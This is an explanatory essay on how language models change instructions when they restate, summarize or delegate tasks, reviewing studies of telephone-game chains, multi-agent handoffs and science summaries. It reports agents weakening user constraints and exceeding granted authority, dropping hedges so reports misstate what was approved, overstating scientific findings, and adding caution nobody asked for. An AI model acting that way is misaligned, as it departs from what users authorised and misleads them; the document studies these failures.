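# How language models change instructions when they restate or divide tasks

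## What can change when a model restates or divides a task

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop. The tools might be a mailbox, a database or a web browser. During a job, the model often rewords the task. A *restatement* is a new wording of a task that a model produces for a user, for itself or for another agent. A *decomposition* splits a task into subtasks, each with its own written instruction. In both cases, the new wording may not mean quite what the person who asked for the task meant.

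Some of these shifts in meaning are surely accidents. The rest may go in the same direction across requests and models. If so, the next question is which stage of training causes this.

### Where restatement happens

In the simplest case, the model summarizes the request. A user writes three paragraphs, the model replies with one sentence stating its interpretation of the task, and the user can correct that sentence before work starts. Users often don't get to correct other restatements because they never read them.

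A model can restate or divide a task by writing a plan. Anthropic describes agents that write a to-do list or a file of notes, store it outside the conversation and read it back later, so that they are then working from their own wording. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant in which a model draws up a graph of subtasks and a conventional scheduler runs it. If the model leaves a condition out of the graph, the scheduler has no record that the user set it.

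The most is at stake when a model writes instructions for other agents. A *lead agent* divides a task and writes the instructions, and a *worker* carries one of them out. (Engineers also call the lead agent an orchestrator or supervisor, and the worker a subagent.) A *handoff* is when one agent passes a written instruction to the next. In an account of its research system, which Willison excerpts, Anthropic says a lead agent should give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. The worker may have little else to go on. In Nous Research's agent software, a worker starts with an empty conversation and receives only what the lead agent typed into two fields, "goal" and "context", plus any project files in a shared folder. LangChain's widely used agent software also leaves the worker's input to the lead agent by default, although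 a developer can choose to pass on the whole conversation. Whether the user's own words reach the worker therefore depends on how the system is designed.

A request can also go through several handoffs. In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built test systems with one, two or three levels of supervisors. In the deepest, a request goes through three handoffs before it reaches an agent that can act on it, and results return by the same route. Anthropic notes that a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or two thousand. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* compares a badly divided job to the children's game of telephone.

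The last place is *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long conversation nears that limit, the software has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that a developer can keep the most recent turns word for word while the summary replaces the older ones. The original request is usually among the oldest turns, so it is the part most likely to be reworded. UK AISI's *Compaction*, documentation for the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, lists summarizing alongside methods that only delete old messages, which can lose a condition but cannot reword one. Both summaries and deletions can silently drop a limit that the user set early on, as Zhu and colleagues point out, and when a summary does so, later steps build on the faulty version without correcting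 it.

The models that do this writing are trained in two stages. The first produces a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text and may respond to a request by continuing the page, perhaps with a second request. The second, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers, preferences and rewards. Post-training often uses a *reward model*, a separate model trained to score answers, and these scores guide the assistant's training. If the scores favour long or careful answers, for instance, the assistant could learn a bias toward them that nobody intended.

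### Six tendencies, on one request

The request "Draft replies to the ten oldest complaints, but send nothing" specifies an action, a set of cases, and a *constraint* (a limit on how the agent may do the task). It leaves other details open, including the tone and length of the replies and whether complaints already settled still count. The table gives a faulty restatement for each tendency under study.

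| Tendency | What happens to the meaning | Faulty restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading | The words survive and their evident purpose does not | "Write a reply to each of the ten complaints with the earliest dates, including those we have already settled. Do not press Send." |
| Added caution and hedging | Warnings, checks or qualifiers appear that the user did not ask for | "Prepare tentative replies to the ten oldest complaints, admit no fault, and have a lawyer check each one. Send nothing." |
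| Narrowed scope | The instruction covers fewer cases or actions | "Draft replies to the ten oldest billing complaints. Send nothing." |
| Broadened scope | The instruction covers more cases or actions | "Draft replies to all open complaints, oldest first. Send nothing." |
| Silent default | The model fills a gap in the request without saying so | "Draft replies of about 100 words, each offering a 10 per cent refund, to the ten oldest complaints. Send nothing." |
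| Verbosity | The text grows and the content does not | "Your objective is to produce drafts of replies to complaints. The complaints in question are the oldest ones, of which there are ten. Each of the ten needs a draft. Please note that this task covers drafting and does not cover sending, so send nothing." |

*Scope* means the set of cases, actions or claims that an instruction or statement covers. A *silent default* is an assumption that a model makes, without saying so, where the request left something open. The rows overlap. For example, the refund offer is a silent default, but it also broadens what the company commits to. A long restatement has more room for invented details than a short one.

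Narrowing a constraint broadens what the worker may do. Suppose "send nothing" becomes "do not send the replies to customers". The constraint now covers fewer actions, so the worker could email the drafts to an outside contractor without breaking any rule it has seen. One scorer might reasonably call this restatement narrower and another broader. Below, "narrower" and "broader" always refer to what the worker may or must do, so a weakened constraint counts as broader.

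### Direction, bias and noise

An *interpretive tendency* is a change of meaning that a model makes more often in one direction than in the opposite one. The *direction* of a change can be broader or narrower, more or less cautious, or longer or shorter. One bad restatement isn't enough to show a tendency, so a researcher can collect many restatements and score each against the original, with -1 for narrower, 0 for unchanged and +1 for broader.

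Suppose model A restates the complaints request 20 times, and 9 versions come out narrower, 1 broader and 10 unchanged. The average score is (-9 + 1) / 20 = -0.4. Model B produces 5 narrower versions, 5 broader and 10 unchanged, for an average of 0. Both models change the meaning in 10 of 20 versions, so they are equally unreliable, but only A tends to narrow the request. The average signed change is the *bias*, and the scatter around that average is the *noise*. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that label texts. Random error has no consistent direction, while systematic error departs from the target consistently and predictably.

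Measuring both takes two numbers. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), which compares grades from models with grades from people, therefore reports the average signed error, which shows whether a model is harsh or lenient, and the average size of the error regardless of sign. A and B have the same average error size, 0.5. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) analyzes repeated answers from one fixed model using a formula in which error equals bias squared plus variance, the usual measure of noise. With these scores, the average squared error is 0.5 for both models. For B, all of it is variance. For A, 0.16 is squared bias and 0.34 is variance, so noise makes up about two thirds of A's squared error even though A narrows nine times for every time it broadens.

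If a changed restatement were equally likely to go either way, ten changes would split 9 to 1 or more unevenly about 2 per cent of the time, and 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Model A's result would therefore be decent evidence of a bias on this request, while a 7 to 3 split would be almost none.

Hägele and colleagues point out that bias exists only relative to a target. The request specifies "ten" and "send nothing", so the targets for those are clear. It sets no target for the tone of the replies because the user never chose one. A researcher who wants to call an unstated default "too formal" therefore needs an outside standard, such as what most people in the user's position would have wanted.

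### One-sided measures

An average change of zero can hide many losses if gains cancel them out. *TokDrift* (2025), which tests models on slightly rewritten program code, finds this problem with ordinary accuracy scores, so it counts how many answers flip between right and wrong in either direction. That count measures the amount of change but not its direction, so A and B would again look identical. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) separately counts flips from wrong to right and from right to wrong, as shares of the same total. The equivalent for restatements is to report both shares, 9 in 20 narrower and 1 in 20 broader.

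Many studies of delegation use a *one-sided measure*, a score that can record change in only one direction, such as limits lost but never limits added. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, a model acting as judge reads each handoff and marks the user's constraint as preserved, weakened or absent. The judge cannot mark a constraint as tightened, so if a lead agent turned "send nothing" into "send nothing, and do not open the customer database", the constraint would still count as preserved. This is reasonable for their purpose, since they ask whether agents exceed the authority the user gave them, and by their rules an agent may narrow that authority but never widen it. However, we can't tell from these scores whether models tend to loosen constraints more often than they tighten them.

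Suppose a study finds that a lead agent weakened the constraint in 5 of 20 handoffs, and we score each weakening as +1, each tightening as -1 and no change as 0. If the agent tightened the constraint in none of the others, the average is +0.25 and the agent leans towards permissiveness. If it tightened 5, the average is 0 and its errors are evenly split between the two directions. If it tightened 12, the average is -0.35 and the agent is too strict overall. A measure that counts only weakening gives 5 in 20 in every case. It shows how often constraints are weakened, which matters a great deal to someone whose mail was sent without approval, but it can't show whether the agent leans in one direction or errs equally in both.

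Even with a two-way score, random errors can look like a consistent shift when a request is at the end of a scale. If a request permits zero emails, random errors in restating that number can only raise it, so the average change will be above zero. The measure of Thakur and colleagues has the same limitation, because a model that answers 95 of 100 problems correctly can lose 95 correct answers but gain only 5. A fair test of direction uses requests whose numbers can rise or fall, such as "ten complaints", which can become eight or twelve.

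### Three kinds of consistency

A tendency can be consistent in three senses. It may recur when the same model restates the same request again, when the user words the request differently (for instance, "Don't send anything yet, just write answers to the ten complaints that have waited longest"), or when models from different developers restate it. A tendency can be consistent in one sense but not the others. For example, a model might drop the word "oldest" every time it restates one phrasing of a request, but never when it restates another.

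In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) offers a way to separate the effect of wording from errors that persist across wordings. The study checks whether a model's probability estimates agree with one another, and it asks some of its questions in three wordings. Potash treats disagreement that changes with the wording as noise and the rest as persistent error. Potash then divides the persistent error into a direction shared by all items and a spread between items. A model that always narrows mail requests and always broadens calendar requests would have a large persistent error but a shared direction near zero. However, Potash asks each wording only once, so the wording noise also includes ordinary variation between runs. Thakur and colleagues avoid this by switching off the random element in the model's choice of words, but this means they learn nothing about how repeated runs vary.

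For comparisons across models, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, supply a useful piece of bookkeeping. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as pleasantness, with five runs for each rating, and broke every rating down into a sum. Carried over to restatements, the sum reads:

score = shared average + effect of the request + effect of the model + effect of this model on this request + run-to-run noise

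If the shared average is clearly below zero and the effects of individual models are small, language models in general narrow what people ask of them. If the shared average is near zero and the model effects are large, the tendency to narrow or broaden requests is specific to particular models. A large effect of the request would mean that certain phrasings or subjects shift every model in the same direction. Estimating all five terms requires several models, many requests and repeated runs of each combination.

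### What each kind of study can show

Some experiments feed each restatement back into a model for many rounds. Small changes may add up, which makes a slight tendency easier to see, and texts with different starting points may drift towards the same *attractor*, a value or form towards which repeated restatement moves them. Comparing summaries with their sources is a better way to measure the effect of a single restatement. A checker can count the claims that grew as well as those that shrank. These comparisons use documents, though, and a model might treat instructions differently.

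Studies of delegation come closest to the complaints example because they examine the instructions that lead agents write and check whether those instructions drop limits or add details that nobody supplied. One-sided measures also do the most harm in these studies. Tests with reworded and ambiguous requests infer the model's interpretation from its answer rather than from a written restatement, so they are the natural way to test consistency across wordings.

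Researchers compare a model before and after post-training to find out which stage of training a tendency comes from. No other kind of study separates the two stages as directly, but the comparison is difficult because a base model does not reliably follow a request to restate anything. Finally, reports from developers and users cover models in daily use on real work. These reports don't include the total number of tasks, so they can't show how often a problem occurs. People are also much more likely to report an agent that emails forty customers without permission than a worker that drafts eight replies when the user wanted ten.

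## Experiments that repeat a restatement many times

In a transmission chain, a model restates a text, a fresh copy of the model restates the result, and so on for a fixed number of steps. Each copy after the first receives only the instruction and the latest version. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) took the design from research on people, where Frederic Bartlett introduced it in 1932.

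### How a small bias adds up

Suppose a request covers ten complaints, and each restatement raises that number by a bias of b = 0.1 on average, with an independent random error of standard deviation s = 0.5. The bias adds up, so the average drift after n restatements is nb. The random errors partly cancel, so the scatter grows more slowly, as s√n. Drift and scatter are equal when n = (s/b)², which here is 25 restatements.

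| Restatements | Average drift | Scatter | Chains that end above ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 98% |

The last column assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. After one step, upward and downward changes are almost equally common. After 100 steps, the average request covers twenty complaints, and almost every chain has moved in the same direction.

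A chain has no statistical advantage over the same number of separate restatements. If a researcher averages 25 single restatements of the original request, the expected change is 0.1 and the scatter of the average is 0.5/√25, also 0.1, so the two are again equal. But a chain makes the change larger and easier to see, like the difference between ten complaints and twenty. It also shows whether the change continues, slows down or reverses. However, from the second step on, the model is restating text that a model wrote, and its bias there may differ from its bias on a user's own words.

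### Why the drift can stop

A constant bias is a poor description of many properties. A model that lengthens a 50-word request may well shorten a 500-word one. The attractor model allows for this:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + (1 − a)·x* + noise

Here x(t) is the value after t steps, x* is the attractor, and a is the fraction of the distance from x* that remains after each step. If a = 0.8 and the attractor is 200 words, then, ignoring noise, a 50-word text grows to 80 words, then 104, 123, 139 and, after five steps, about 151. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the average drift can never exceed the initial gap of 150 words.

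The scatter stays bounded for the same reason. If one restatement adds 20 words too many, the next step removes a fifth of that excess, and later steps remove most of the rest. Because old errors shrink as new ones are added, the total scatter levels off at s/√(1 − a²), or about 1.7 times the noise of a single step. With a constant bias, nothing removes old errors, so they accumulate without limit.

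In the example, a 50-word text gains 30 words in the first step and a 350-word text loses 30. Averaging the two changes would show no bias, even though the model brings both texts closer to the same length. Testing only short texts would suggest that the model always lengthens them. Researchers need starting texts on both sides of an attractor to find it.

### The telephone-game study

Perez and colleagues chose 20 human-written starting texts with a wide range of values, including scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. They ran these through six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. In each chain, they told the model to rephrase the text without modifying its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of text, model and instruction, for a total of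 1,800 chains.

At each step, software scored four properties of the text. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful, from 0 to 1. Positivity runs from -1 to 1 and depends on how positive or negative the words are. Difficulty is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs, calculated from sentence length and the use of long words. Length is the number of characters.

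One starting text is an angry message. The writer tells someone they are no friend, quotes that person's jibes about the writer's service in Vietnam, and ends with a string of insults. After 50 rephrasings by GPT-3.5, the writer needs to end "our friendship" because the other person will not apologize. The quoted jibes and most of the insults are gone, and the writer now acknowledges a friendship that the original denied. When the instruction was to continue the message instead, it ended as a farewell to a dead friend.

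To estimate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value after 50 steps from its value in the original text. A slope of 0 means that every chain ends at about the same value wherever it began, while a slope of 1 means that the differences between the starting texts remain in full. They defined the attractor's strength as 1 minus the slope, and its position as the value at which the line predicts no change, which is the intercept divided by (1 − slope). For example, a line with an intercept of 150 words and a slope of 0.25 gives an attractor at 200 words with a strength of 0.75. As a check, they estimated the attractors from the first ten steps alone, and the texts shifted towards the predicted positions by step 50.

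Strength in this sense describes the whole chain. In the attractor model above, the slope after 50 steps is a⁵⁰. If each step closes only 2 per cent of the gap (a = 0.98), the slope is 0.36 and the strength is 0.64. An attractor can therefore be strong even when each restatement barely changes the text. The method also assumes one attractor per condition. In the two Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, so a single fitted position can fall between them, where there are few texts.

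The properties changed in very different ways. Toxicity scores quickly collapsed to a narrow peak near zero. The scale's floor doesn't explain this, because a floor would push the average up. Positivity hardly changed under the instruction to rephrase, but the freer instructions made texts more positive. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer.

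A formal comparison of the models' attractor positions for length found no clear differences, but this isn't evidence that the models agree, because the uncertainty intervals are about as wide as the analysis's starting assumptions would produce without any data. The comparison was informative for positivity, where it put Llama3-8B's attractor below those of four other models.

Attractors were strongest when the instruction was to continue a text, weaker when it was to take inspiration from it, and weakest when it was to rephrase it. Strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for continuing than for rephrasing, on the scale from 0 to 1. These tasks differ in more than freedom, so Perez and colleagues also asked Llama3-8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again meant stronger attraction for every property except length. Five alternative wordings of each instruction made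 little difference. A lead agent that turns a vague goal into a detailed brief has more freedom than one that passes on a finished brief, so I expect its own tendencies to affect the result more.

Results from the first step can also be a poor guide to later ones. On one text, with the instruction to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's first version was less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. Post-training also moved some attractors, with the post-trained versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B settling on shorter and more difficult texts than their base versions did.

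### Paraphrases that go round in circles

A chain can also settle into a loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase sentences and paragraphs for 15 rounds, and measured how many characters changed between versions. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. In one example, a sentence about the US Senate describes the filibuster as a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority. The next version changes these words to "protection" and "overpowering", and the one after that uses "safeguard" again.

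The proposed explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model with no memory of earlier rounds can easily return from B to A. Translation, polishing and rewriting in a formal style are also reversible and produced similar loops. When the model could also see the previous version and had to avoid it, the loop grew to three steps.

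Wang and colleagues scored the loops by the average similarity between versions two rounds apart, where 1 means identical. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B 0.60. The loops survived several attempts to break them:

- Picking one of four prompts at random in each round left the two-step pattern in place.
- So did alternating between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.
- A more elaborate prompt that demanded varied grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67.
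- Replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered it only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

Part of the effect comes from the set-up. In each round the software generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which favours repetition. The loops weakened when it picked a candidate at random instead. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern over 50 rounds. Chains soon fell into exact repeats when the model always took the most likely next token, but kept producing new sentences for much longer when it chose with some randomness.

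The two studies differ on whether models share an attractor. Wang and colleagues think they do, because other models' paraphrases became increasingly predictable to Llama3-8B over the rounds. Geng and colleagues saw different models settle on different sentences. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B switched between "begin" and "start", while Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Both results can be true, since a wording can be predictable to a model that wouldn't produce it. Llama's versions also contain a small silent default, because the original sentence doesn't say that the prologue belongs to a story.

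A stable loop tells us little about meaning. A chain might drop a condition in the first round and then alternate for ever between two tidy versions that both lack it. Nor does every instruction lead to convergence. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026)

, a study of such loops, points to earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing drew meanings together while repeated negation could scatter them.

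### Translation chains

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated translation changes the facts in a text. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B translate English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. After each round trip, a judge model broke the new English text into small claims and checked each against the original.

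Repeated translation into Thai and back turned the value of a car in one news item into a fine and then into compensation. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and by the hundredth, the compensation had gone to a small car.

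When the intermediate language was Thai, accuracy on news articles fell four to five times as steeply as when it was French, with either model. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. Mixing languages and models made accuracy fall faster. In chains that passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the judge could confirm only about 5 per cent of the claims after ten rounds. But for Thai, a chain that used both models did better than Mistral-7B alone and worse than Llama-3.1-8B alone.

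Switching off almost all randomness helped: accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail, also preserved more of the original. Plain rephrasing in English lost facts too, and the losses had not levelled off after 100 rounds.

These scores measure how far a text has moved from the original, but they can't show whether the surviving claims became broader or narrower, or more or less certain. The claim check also tests only whether the original supports each claim in the new text, so an invented claim lowers the score, but omitting a claim may not.

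The chains described so far used ordinary texts such as news, book summaries and film scripts. A news story contains no limits that a later agent must obey, so these results may not carry over to instructions. Almost all of the models also date from 2024 or earlier, though Geng and colleagues alternated the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash with GPT-4o-mini in one test and found that some sentences still recurred.

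### Chains of instructions and newer models

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a series of handoffs. Each chain began with a short brief for a task such as a software migration. The brief contained twelve invented facts, including names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. Six agents then reissued the brief in turn, each seeing only the previous version. A grading model answered twelve questions from each version, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

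With DeepSeek V4 Flash, at least 97 per cent of the facts remained after all six steps in every format tested, and most of the small loss came at the first step. Free prose was the only format that kept losing facts after that, and it lost just 0.4 percentage points between the first step and the sixth. When the prompt told agents to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word, they lost nothing. Adding a small analysis task, which asked each agent to identify the most urgent item, made almost no difference.

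A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did far worse, retaining between 61 and 82 per cent of the facts after six steps, depending on the format. Between the first step and the last, it lost 22 percentage points in free prose and 5 with a fixed set of labelled fields, although it had lost more facts in the first step with the fields than with free prose.

Zeng also tested whether chains repair mistakes. In chains run with the small model, a program replaced the name of the person in charge with a wrong one after the third step. The wrong name survived the next three steps in 83 to 100 per cent of chains. An agent that sees only the latest version cannot tell that the name is wrong, so accurate copying preserves an early mistake as reliably as the user's own words.

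These results show that long chains need not degrade when a capable model is told to pass everything on. Real lead agents often have to select, compress and divide instead. Zeng contrasts the results with work by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages of delegation. Zeng attributes such collapses to stages that transform the content. Zeng's score, which is based on twelve questions, would not change if an agent added a requirement.

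*The Telephone Game for Local LLMs* (2026), an informal test, gave models more freedom by not telling them to preserve the meaning. Each of 17 openly available models paraphrased a three-step pasta recipe "for the next agent" 30 times, and software scored how similar each version was to the original. The final versions varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B suddenly switched to customer-service phrases after about ten steps, and a medical model drifted towards clinical language. The best performer, a version of Qwen3, scored 0.91 out of 1, and the write-up describes its core facts as intact. Yet its final recipe adds a "full, rolling boil" and leaves out the sauce. One recipe is thin evidence about any of these models, but it shows that a version can score high on similarity even after losing part of the instructions.

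Neither Zeng's experiment nor the recipe test tracked tone or whether texts of different lengths converge, so they don't show whether the directions Perez and colleagues found in 2024 hold for instructions and newer models. The best recent evidence of a direction concerns certainty. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated an office in which a finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to support a discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. Agents with different roles then write a summary of the deal, an entry in the customer database, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K2.6, each went through the simulation 15 times.

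The manager's hedge was missing from 137 of the 146 first summaries that could be scored. Scope was wrong in at most 3.3 per cent of documents at any stage. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. All ten models made this mistake at least once, from 1 run in 15 for Grok 4.3 to 9 in 15 for DeepSeek V3.2.

The share of documents that misstated the manager's degree of certainty fell from 94 per cent in the first summaries to 36 per cent in the final emails, so errors did not simply build up from one document to the next. Errors about whether the committee had decided rose at first, from 2 per cent of summaries to 29 per cent of database entries. These errors most often entered through the database's status field. Because the documents have different purposes and forms, the experiment is more like real office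 work than a pure chain is, but it is harder to fit to either formula above.

Losing a hedge makes a text sound more certain, whereas people often complain that language models add caution. Ma and colleagues saw the same loss of hedges when they audited 100 records from seven other agent systems, where later agents repeatedly restated an earlier uncertainty as an established fact. But the meeting in their simulation always starts with a hedge, which a summary can keep or lose. To test whether summaries also add caution, the simulation would also need meetings in which the committee had clearly approved the discount, and a count of the summaries that made the approval sound tentative.

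## Summaries compared with their sources

Researchers have a model summarize or reword a varied set of texts, then score each original and its new version on the same features, such as which people a claim covers or how certain it sounds. Unlike the office simulation, these studies can show added caution as well as lost caution.

A summary can be checked against its original, while an open request provides no such text for comparison. If an abstract reports a result for women over 60 and the summary reports it for women, a reader can see that the summary is broader without guessing what the scientists had in mind.

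### A study of 4,900 science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 summaries of full articles from ten models. The 200 abstracts came from leading journals, half of them medical, such as *The Lancet*, and half multidisciplinary, such as *Nature*. Each text counted as "generalized" if its conclusions had at least one of these features:

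- a generic statement, which describes a whole category without a quantity ("statins reduce heart attacks", not "statins reduced heart attacks in 60 per cent of the patients")
- the present tense, because "reduced" ties a result to the people studied and "reduces" does not
- advice to act, such as a recommendation that doctors prescribe the drug

All other texts counted as "restricted". Two researchers coded the texts, and a third recoded 100 of them without knowing which came from models and largely agreed.

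One of the abstracts describes a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The table compares the abstract's conclusion with LLaMA 3.3 70B's version.

| | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Missing |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Missing |
| Result | "Was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar | "Is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar |
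| Body mass index | No effect | Missing |

The summary keeps the main group of patients and may well be true. But a doctor who read only the summary could expect the drug to work for years or to help with weight. "Effective" also leaves out that the trial compared the drug with a placebo, not another treatment. Nothing in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote corresponds to the word "safe".

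### Differences between models and prompts

Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals, but the models differed greatly. The next table covers the 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had a generalized conclusion. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalized summaries, plain request | Generalized summaries, accuracy prompt |
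|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that summaries from six models generalized significantly more than the abstracts did. One of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, had a p-value of 0.047, which is above the study's corrected significance threshold of 0.025. None of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the originals.

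They also counted how often the models narrowed an abstract's claims. Given the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed 2. These counts overstate its tendency to broaden, because there were 80 restricted abstracts to broaden and only 20 generalized ones to narrow. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89 per cent of the restricted abstracts and narrowed 10 per cent of the generalized ones, and ChatGPT-4o broadened 60 per cent and narrowed 15 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18 per cent and narrowed 15 per cent, so it showed no clear tendency in either direction. The narrowing percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 abstracts.

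Newer models tended to do worse. Generalized conclusions became more common from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3, across three versions of Claude, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4o, though they were less common in ChatGPT-4.5 than in ChatGPT-4o. Part of the increase could come from a change in method, because the figures for the older models come from a programming interface with a fixed temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), while most of the newer models ran on public chat sites with unknown settings. But both LLaMA models ran through the interface at the same temperature, and they showed the largest increase.

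At temperature 0, the least random setting, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. The accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90, 95 per cent interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with it. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to the way people who try not to think of something think of it more, but they didn't test that explanation. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt doesn't mention scope, and a sweeping statement may not look inaccurate.

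*NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarizes research for doctors, had published an expert's summary of each of the 100 full articles, all medical, so the study could compare three models with people. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, had 4.85 times the experts' odds of a generalized conclusion (95 per cent interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. For example, if a quarter of the experts' summaries had contained generalized conclusions, about 62 per cent of the models' summaries would have, which is two and a half times the experts' rate. The comparison included no Claude model, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

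### Is a broader summary a worse one?

The psychologist Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects to judging summaries against abstracts, which are among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper. The discussion section of the same paper often makes broader claims than the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee marked as too broad. Readers also expect a summary to interpret its source to some extent. In Grawitch's view, the study therefore measures how closely a summary follows a text, but not whether a broader claim is an exaggeration or a reasonable inference.

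Peters and Chin-Yee agree that they did not judge whether the broader claims were well supported. For restatement, however, fidelity is what matters, because a user who specifies the ten oldest complaints has not asked the model to infer a more general policy. The comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch* also answers part of the objection, since those texts are summaries too, though Grawitch considers them unusually careful ones.

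Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on the study itself with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. A test on one article can't show that newer models have stopped broadening claims, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 rates still apply.

The effect of broader wording depends on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate scientific conclusions in generic, past-tense and hedged versions. Laypeople rated the generic versions as more widely applicable than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and both models gave higher ratings still. So when a model drops "in this trial", a lay reader may draw a broader conclusion than a scientist would from the same sentence.

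In the same study, people and models chose the best wording for reporting a statistically significant result of medium size. Among people, 6 per cent chose the bare generic and 64 per cent chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, often on the grounds that it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly preferred "this study suggests", as people did. But DeepSeek often broadened claims in the 2025 tests, so a preference for careful wording doesn't guarantee careful summaries.

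### When models remove hedges and when they add them

A summary can be both broader and more hedged than its source. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee did not cause significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The word "suggest" adds a hedge, but the present tense extends the claim beyond the people in the trial. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so their results don't show whether summaries gain or lose hedges.

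Assistants' reputation for adding warnings comes from the answers they give, and it may be out of date even for those. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that 26.3 per cent of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, compared with 0.97 per cent in 2025.

The most useful evidence on restatements comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They gave five models 397 sentences about scientific findings to paraphrase or rewrite as *New York Times* reporting, and 800 sentences from radiology reports to paraphrase or simplify for patients. A judge model compared each new sentence with the original, without being told which was which, and chose the one that expressed more certainty. People often disagree about such comparisons, but the judge's choices matched the average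 human rating more closely than a typical person's did.

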